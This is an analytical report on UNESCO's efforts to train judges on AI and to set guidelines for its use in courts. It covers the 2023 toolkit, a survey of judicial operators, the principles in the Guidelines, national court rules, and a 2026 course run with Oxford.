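In Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2022), UNESCO announced that the next step would be a toolkit. It published this as Stankovich (2023), *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary*, a 212-page manual for judges, prosecutors, public lawyers, law schools and judicial training institutes. The lead author was Miriam Stankovich, a digital policy specialist at a development consultancy near Washington. The European Commission funded the toolkit.

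UNESCO justified the toolkit with two surveys from 2022. In one, 90% of the 32 African countries surveyed asked for help training their judiciaries on AI. The other covered judicial operators in 100 countries and found that they needed to understand AI better. This is probably the survey IndiaAI reported, in which 85% of 1,265 respondents were interested in learning how AI systems work and how justice systems use them.

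The African result is the stronger evidence because it came from countries, while the global survey drew on the Judges' Initiative's network of former participants, who are likely to be keener on UNESCO courses than the average judge. It is also easy to say yes to free training. UNESCO had already settled on a six-module online course by December 2021, so the surveys did not determine whether there would be any AI training.

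The toolkit has four modules, each with activities and further reading. The Spanish edition, Stankovich, Feldfeber and colleagues (2023), *Kit de herramientas global sobre IA y el Estado de derecho*, includes a template for a training agenda and an ethical impact assessment for AI systems. These features make the toolkit a successor to the 2017 manual for judicial schools. According to eucrim's *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, UNESCO and Oxford drew on it for their 2026 course on AI.

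The opening module explains how AI works, why data matters, and why even experts may be unable to trace how a system reached its answer. It also has a section on keeping a "human in the loop", the safeguard Ferrari had criticised. In the 2024 session, Stankovich said that AI offered courts many opportunities as long as it supported people and a human stayed in the loop. Ferrari also wanted courts to use AI, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But a rule that a human must approve the output does little to ensure that the person has the time, information and confidence to reject it.

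The second module covers uses of AI in the justice system, with case studies, and the third covers ethics and bias. Three members of DataGénero wrote the part on bias and gender equality. One of them, Yasmín Quiroga, works at a criminal court in Buenos Aires.

A made-up example shows why judges need to know where a system's data came from. Two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people with a criminal record, and 200 in each go on to commit another crime. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch 100 of the 200. In the second they catch 50. A program that learns from arrest records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to reoffend, although the true rate is the same in both. Checking the program against later arrests won't reveal the error if the patrols have not changed, because the new records have the same flaw. A judge who sees only a risk score and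 a certificate of accuracy would not be able to detect the error.

The toolkit deals with evidence partly in a section on facial recognition, other biometric identification and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. Aldana had asked in 2021 what deepfake videos would mean for the rules of evidence. A fake recording can get an innocent person convicted, and a guilty person can claim that a real recording is fake.

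The last and longest module covers human rights, with more than 40 pages on the rights that AI can affect. According to the foreword, courts can already use human rights law, constitutional safeguards and data protection law against discriminatory systems. Sibal made the same argument in 2024, when he said that judges in countries without an AI law did not have to wait for one. This is the toolkit's most useful idea, because legislation can take years and defendants with doubtful risk scores are already in court. Its weakness is that equality law forbids discrimination but doesn't provide a method for finding it in software. For that, a judge needs the technical modules, and probably also an independent expert and an order forcing the vendor to hand over its data.

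## The survey, the court guidelines and the Oxford course

In late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, UNESCO surveyed people who work in justice systems about their use of AI. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, helped design and run the survey. He also wrote the first draft of the Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals, which UNESCO presented as its response to the results.

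### A survey of UNESCO's own network

UNESCO aimed the survey at its network of judicial operators, in which it also counted lawyers and legal researchers. Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) report in *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* that 563 people from 96 countries responded.

Respondents rated their familiarity with AI on a scale from "not at all" to "expert". They also said whether and how often they used AI tools, and chatbots in particular, for their work. Those who did explained how they got access to the tools and what they used them for. Other questions covered risks, training and guidelines at work, and whether UNESCO should publish its own guidelines. About 90% thought it should.

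Of the respondents, 44% had used AI tools at work, but half of those had done so only once or about once a month. That leaves around 120 people who used them more regularly. According to Diplo's record of the launch in Geneva in May 2024, 71% of users relied on free versions, 12% paid for their own subscriptions, and only 16% had tools from their employer. Users mostly turned to chatbots to look up case law, legislation and legal doctrine, which is risky because a chatbot can make up a ruling that sounds real.

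*Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024) cites UNESCO's survey as showing that 93% of respondents were familiar with AI. That figure is generous, because it must include about a fifth of respondents who were only "somewhat" familiar. Only 31% called themselves experts or very familiar, and another 41% were moderately familiar.

The draft also reports that 9% of respondents worked for organisations that had issued AI guidelines or provided training. This number is more useful, but it describes employers, so a judge who had taken UNESCO's own AI course in 2022 could still be among the other 91%.

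These percentages don't represent judges worldwide, because there were about six respondents per country, they already had some connection to UNESCO, and they chose to reply. Gutiérrez and Peralta's work in Colombia suggests that the survey overstated how familiar judges are with AI. They put similar questions to 1,391 judges and court staff who were starting an AI course in early 2024. Of the Colombians, 63% reported minimal knowledge of AI, while only 27% of UNESCO's respondents were "somewhat" familiar with it or less. About a third of the Colombians used AI at work. They had volunteered for the course, so their colleagues may have known even less.

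A better survey would sample judges at random within each country. Brazil's National Council of Justice came closer in 2024 by writing to every magistrate and court employee, but only about 9% of the magistrates and 6% of the staff replied.

In the Colombian study, the share of students using AI at work rose from about a third to nearly half by the end of the 50-hour course. Only 824 people answered the final survey, so some of the rise may come from less interested students dropping out. But if a course makes judges more likely to use AI, teaching them to use it well matters more.

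### Drafting the Guidelines

Gutiérrez's first draft went through two rounds of comments from outside experts in May and June 2024. UNESCO then opened the third draft to public comment until 5 September. Gutiérrez told the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) that December that 92 people and organisations in 41 countries had commented, according to the captions in IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems* (2024). UNESCO had planned to publish the final text in November 2024 but took another year. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) says the guidelines were launched on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable in London. The idea of training judges on AI had come up at the Roundtable five years earlier.

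The credits of the Spanish draft of the Guidelines, Gutiérrez's *Directrices de la UNESCO para el uso de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), list Canela, then still head of the free expression section, among seven UNESCO reviewers. This credit is firmer evidence of his involvement in AI work for courts than anything connected with the 2022 course or the toolkit. But the credits do not show what he suggested, and the draft carries a notice that its views belong to its authors and not necessarily to UNESCO. It would be wrong to quote the Guidelines as Canela's opinions.

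Prateek Sibal, who had also led the work on the course and toolkit, managed the project with Ikran Abdirahman. Their unit dealt with digital policies and digital transformation. The division that Canela has directed since January 2025 has almost the same words in its name, which suggests that he probably became responsible for the unit before the final Guidelines came out.

### Principles and duties

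The consultation draft had thirteen principles, and the published Guidelines have fifteen. The thirteen overlap a good deal, but they fall into four groups:

- **Rights and harm:** Courts should protect human rights, including fair procedure and personal data. They should use AI only for legitimate and proportionate ends, prevent harm, and keep confidential information secure.
- **Knowing the tool:** Judges and courts should understand what a system can and can't do. They should choose systems that are accurate and reliable, and whose workings, training data and margin of error people can understand.
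- **Openness:** Courts should disclose when and how they use AI, keep systems open to audit, and consult the people they affect.
- **Human control:** AI should support people's work. People should oversee it and take responsibility for decisions made with its help.

Anyone who learned the three-part test in the free-expression courses will recognize the proportionality principle, but here a court has to apply it to its own software.

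The draft then separates the duties of judicial organisations from those of individuals. Before a court adopts a system that supports decisions, it should assess the likely effects on people's rights and on access to justice. It should publish the assessment, which may lead it not to adopt the system. Gutiérrez told the Forum that organisations should also give judges and staff access to training before they use AI. According to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, the final version recommends that judicial authorities periodically review how their members use the technology.

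Individual judges should educate themselves about AI and the specific tools they use. They have to ask whether a tool suits the task and whether using it would compromise their independence or the parties' privacy. They remain responsible for the ruling, although a company that supplied a defective system may also be liable.

The division is sensible because judges can't do most of the organisational work. A judge in a small town can check a chatbot's output or refuse to use it, but can't audit it or negotiate a contract that keeps court files private. With 71% of users relying on free tools, much of this work has been left to individuals who aren't equipped to do it.

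### One ruling, step by step

Suppose a judge with hundreds of open cases must decide whether a landlord may evict a tenant for not paying rent. The judge wants to paste the 200-page case file into a free chatbot and ask for a draft ruling.

The first problem is that the file contains the tenant's bank statements and a doctor's letter. According to an article reposted by MINCOM, Cuba's communications ministry, the Guidelines recommend banning personal or confidential data from prompts to commercial tools, because companies often use these prompts to train later models. Deleting the tenant's name may not be enough if the address and medical history still identify the person. Ideally, the court would already have provided a secure tool, after assessing it and training the judge. If it hasn't, the judge should not put the file into the chatbot.

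Even if the court has a secure tool, and it produces a well-written draft eviction order citing three earlier rulings, the judge has to look up all three. Gutiérrez's draft refers to cases in the United States, South Africa and Brazil in which judges or lawyers relied on rulings that did not exist.

All three rulings are real, but the draft omits a fact from page 140 of the file. The tenant stopped paying because the landlord had refused to repair the heating for a whole winter, which could change the result in many countries. Every sentence in the draft is true, so the judge will notice the omission only by reading the file.

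So the order of work matters. A judge who reads the file and decides the case before asking the tool to improve the wording is using AI as support. If the judge instead starts with the tool's draft and skims the file for confirmation, the draft has framed the case, though the judge may sincerely believe otherwise. According to Marval, the Guidelines don't allow automated systems to have a decisive influence on rulings. When a judge has started from a draft, it would be very hard to show whether the tool had that influence.

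Under the principle of transparent use, the judge should also tell the parties about the tool. The tenant's lawyer would then have a reason to ask whether anyone had considered the broken heating. Keeping the prompt and first draft would also help an appeal court and would be one way to satisfy the principle that a system's part in a decision should be traceable.

### Is a judge's approval enough?

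Isabela Ferrari had objected that human approval is a weak safeguard because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, and the Guidelines only partly address this concern.

The principle on human oversight is the weakest part of the answer. Under the draft version, courts should not rely "exclusively" on AI for decisions that may harm people's rights, and should maintain "an appropriate level of human control and involvement". A tired judge who signs a draft decision written by AI after two minutes has not relied on it exclusively. The principle doesn't specify how much involvement is appropriate.

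Some of the other recommendations are much better. Disclosure allows the parties to look for mistakes, and they have a stronger motive to find them than an overworked clerk does. It also addresses Ferrari's complaint about the secrecy around VICTOR. Periodic reviews could reveal that a judge accepts every suggestion. Publishing a system's margin of error would at least warn users that some of its output is wrong.

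These measures still depend on judges having time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026), a report for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, argues that careless checking and heavy workloads often prevent effective oversight and lead to automation bias. Congested courts also have the strongest incentive to adopt AI without proper safeguards. The report points out that summarizing a document, which courts often treat as low-risk, requires deciding which parts are relevant, and that depends on the case.

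Besides warning people about this, courts could require judges to record a provisional view before they see an AI draft, at least in cases where someone may lose their home or their freedom. This would use up some of the time that the AI saves, but a court can't supervise the system without time to check its output.

Another problem with UNESCO's argument for keeping humans in charge is that it relies on AI's limitations. The Guidelines warn that language models combine words by probability and don't understand a case, and the draft concludes that such tools cannot substitute for legal reasoning. This was a common view when Gutiérrez was writing, but AI systems have since become much better at difficult reasoning, and a rule based on their incompetence will look weaker each year. The judge's legal authority and the parties' right to hold someone responsible would be a safer basis for the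 rule.

### Courts that have written their own rules

The Guidelines are not binding. A court has to adopt them, or put something similar in its own rules, before a judge can be penalized for ignoring them.

Paraguay is the clearest example. Its Supreme Court has adopted an AI policy with UNESCO's support, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The policy limits AI to a supporting role and requires courts to disclose when it influences a case. An entry in Universidad de los Andes' database, *Operational Policy establishing guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence systems*, describes its guidelines as mandatory. UNESCO's advice has therefore become an obligation in at least one country, where UNESCO had already trained judges on free expression.

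In August 2024, before the final Guidelines came out, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that judges may use AI as long as it does not replace human judgement. The court cited UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. According to the article reposted by MINCOM, the ruling inspired Colombia's own judicial guidelines in December 2024 and contributed significantly to UNESCO's Guidelines.

Almost everyone agrees that AI should only assist judges, but countries disagree about what counts as assistance, and adopting UNESCO's principle would not by itself settle their differences. Pizarro Zúñiga reports that Colombia's rules bar judges from using generative AI to assess evidence or resolve legal questions. An official pilot in Argentina tested and approved it for interpreting the law, drafting judgments and analysing testimony. Several courts go further and automate simple rulings or decisions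 on whether to admit a case, despite rules against replacing judges.

Judges may welcome the Guidelines anyway. Eliamani Laltaika, a Tanzanian judge who had taken UNESCO's online training, told the Forum in 2024 that some people accused judges who used AI of handing their powers to a machine. He hoped that courts could adapt the Guidelines to their own countries. Tanzanian courts already used AI to transcribe and translate testimony, which helps judges who hear cases in Swahili and have to write in English.

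Laltaika also said that judges in the higher courts have legal research assistants, some of whom use AI. A judge may be reviewing AI-generated work without knowing it. Disclosing AI use to the parties can't work unless assistants are first required to tell the judge about it.

### The Special Rapporteur's view

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, published a report on AI in judicial systems in 2025. The International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems* states that she warned against using AI uncritically and called for transparency, digital training for judges and judicial oversight of new technology. UNESCO would agree with nearly all of this. The UN report also notes that the risks depend on the task and on how a system was developed, bought and deployed, which is close to the reasoning behind UNESCO's impact assessments.

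Satterthwaite and UNESCO differ mainly in emphasis. Satterthwaite considers access to a human judge and a human lawyer essential to judicial independence, so a person in court can insist on it regardless of what the court's management thinks of its software. UNESCO writes for the institutions and gives them a method for choosing and supervising AI. Courts need such a method, but a right to a human judge and lawyer may be more useful to someone whose case a machine has effectively decided.

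Judicial oversight of technology also matters because governments are often parties to cases. Suppose a justice ministry buys software that ranks appeals by urgency, and it puts appeals against the government near the bottom. Judges will hear those appeals later or not at all, even though no minister has told them how to rule. The judiciary should control such a system, even if the ministry pays for it.

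### The course with Oxford

On 27 April 2026, UNESCO and the University of Oxford opened a free online course called *AI, Justice and the Rule of Law*. The course is self-paced and takes about 18 hours, according to the invitation in CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026). It is well under half as long as the main free-expression course in Latin America, so it is easier for a working judge to finish but leaves less time for discussion.

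Oxford's law faculty, business school and school of government developed the course with UNESCO, with support from the European Union. Its academic directors are Ignacio Cofone, who specialises in the regulation of AI, and Philippa Webb. UNESCO launched the course in English and planned French and Spanish versions for June. It was separate from the free-expression course that Canela's former section ran with Oxford's Bonavero Institute.

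Much of the course concerns AI as evidence. According to eucrim, participants learn how to evaluate AI output that a party presents in court and how to avoid relying too heavily on automated systems. Other parts cover judicial independence, fair trials, access to justice, and the effects of AI on women and marginalised groups. The course uses videos, case studies from different countries, exercises and discussions of scenarios. Its emphasis on over-reliance is closer to Ferrari's concern than the 2022 course's module on bias was.

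UNESCO and Oxford do not appear to have published enrolment or completion figures. In-person workshops, such as the one in Bangkok, reach only a few dozen people at a time, but the trainer can watch how judges handle a misleading draft, which is difficult in a self-paced course.

According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and Oxford University launch global AI course for courts*, the most practical new material is a checklist for scrutinising AI systems and their outputs, including outputs used as evidence. If a prosecutor relies on a facial recognition match, for example, the judge would want to know how often the system is wrong, whether anyone tested it on people who look like the defendant, and whether the defence can examine it. A checklist makes the judge less likely to forget one of these questions.

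The company that made the system may refuse to answer, perhaps by claiming the information is a trade secret. A judge can then order disclosure, if the law allows it, or give the match little or no weight. The second option is often better, because it doesn't require the judge to understand the software and it gives prosecutors a reason to buy systems whose makers will answer questions.
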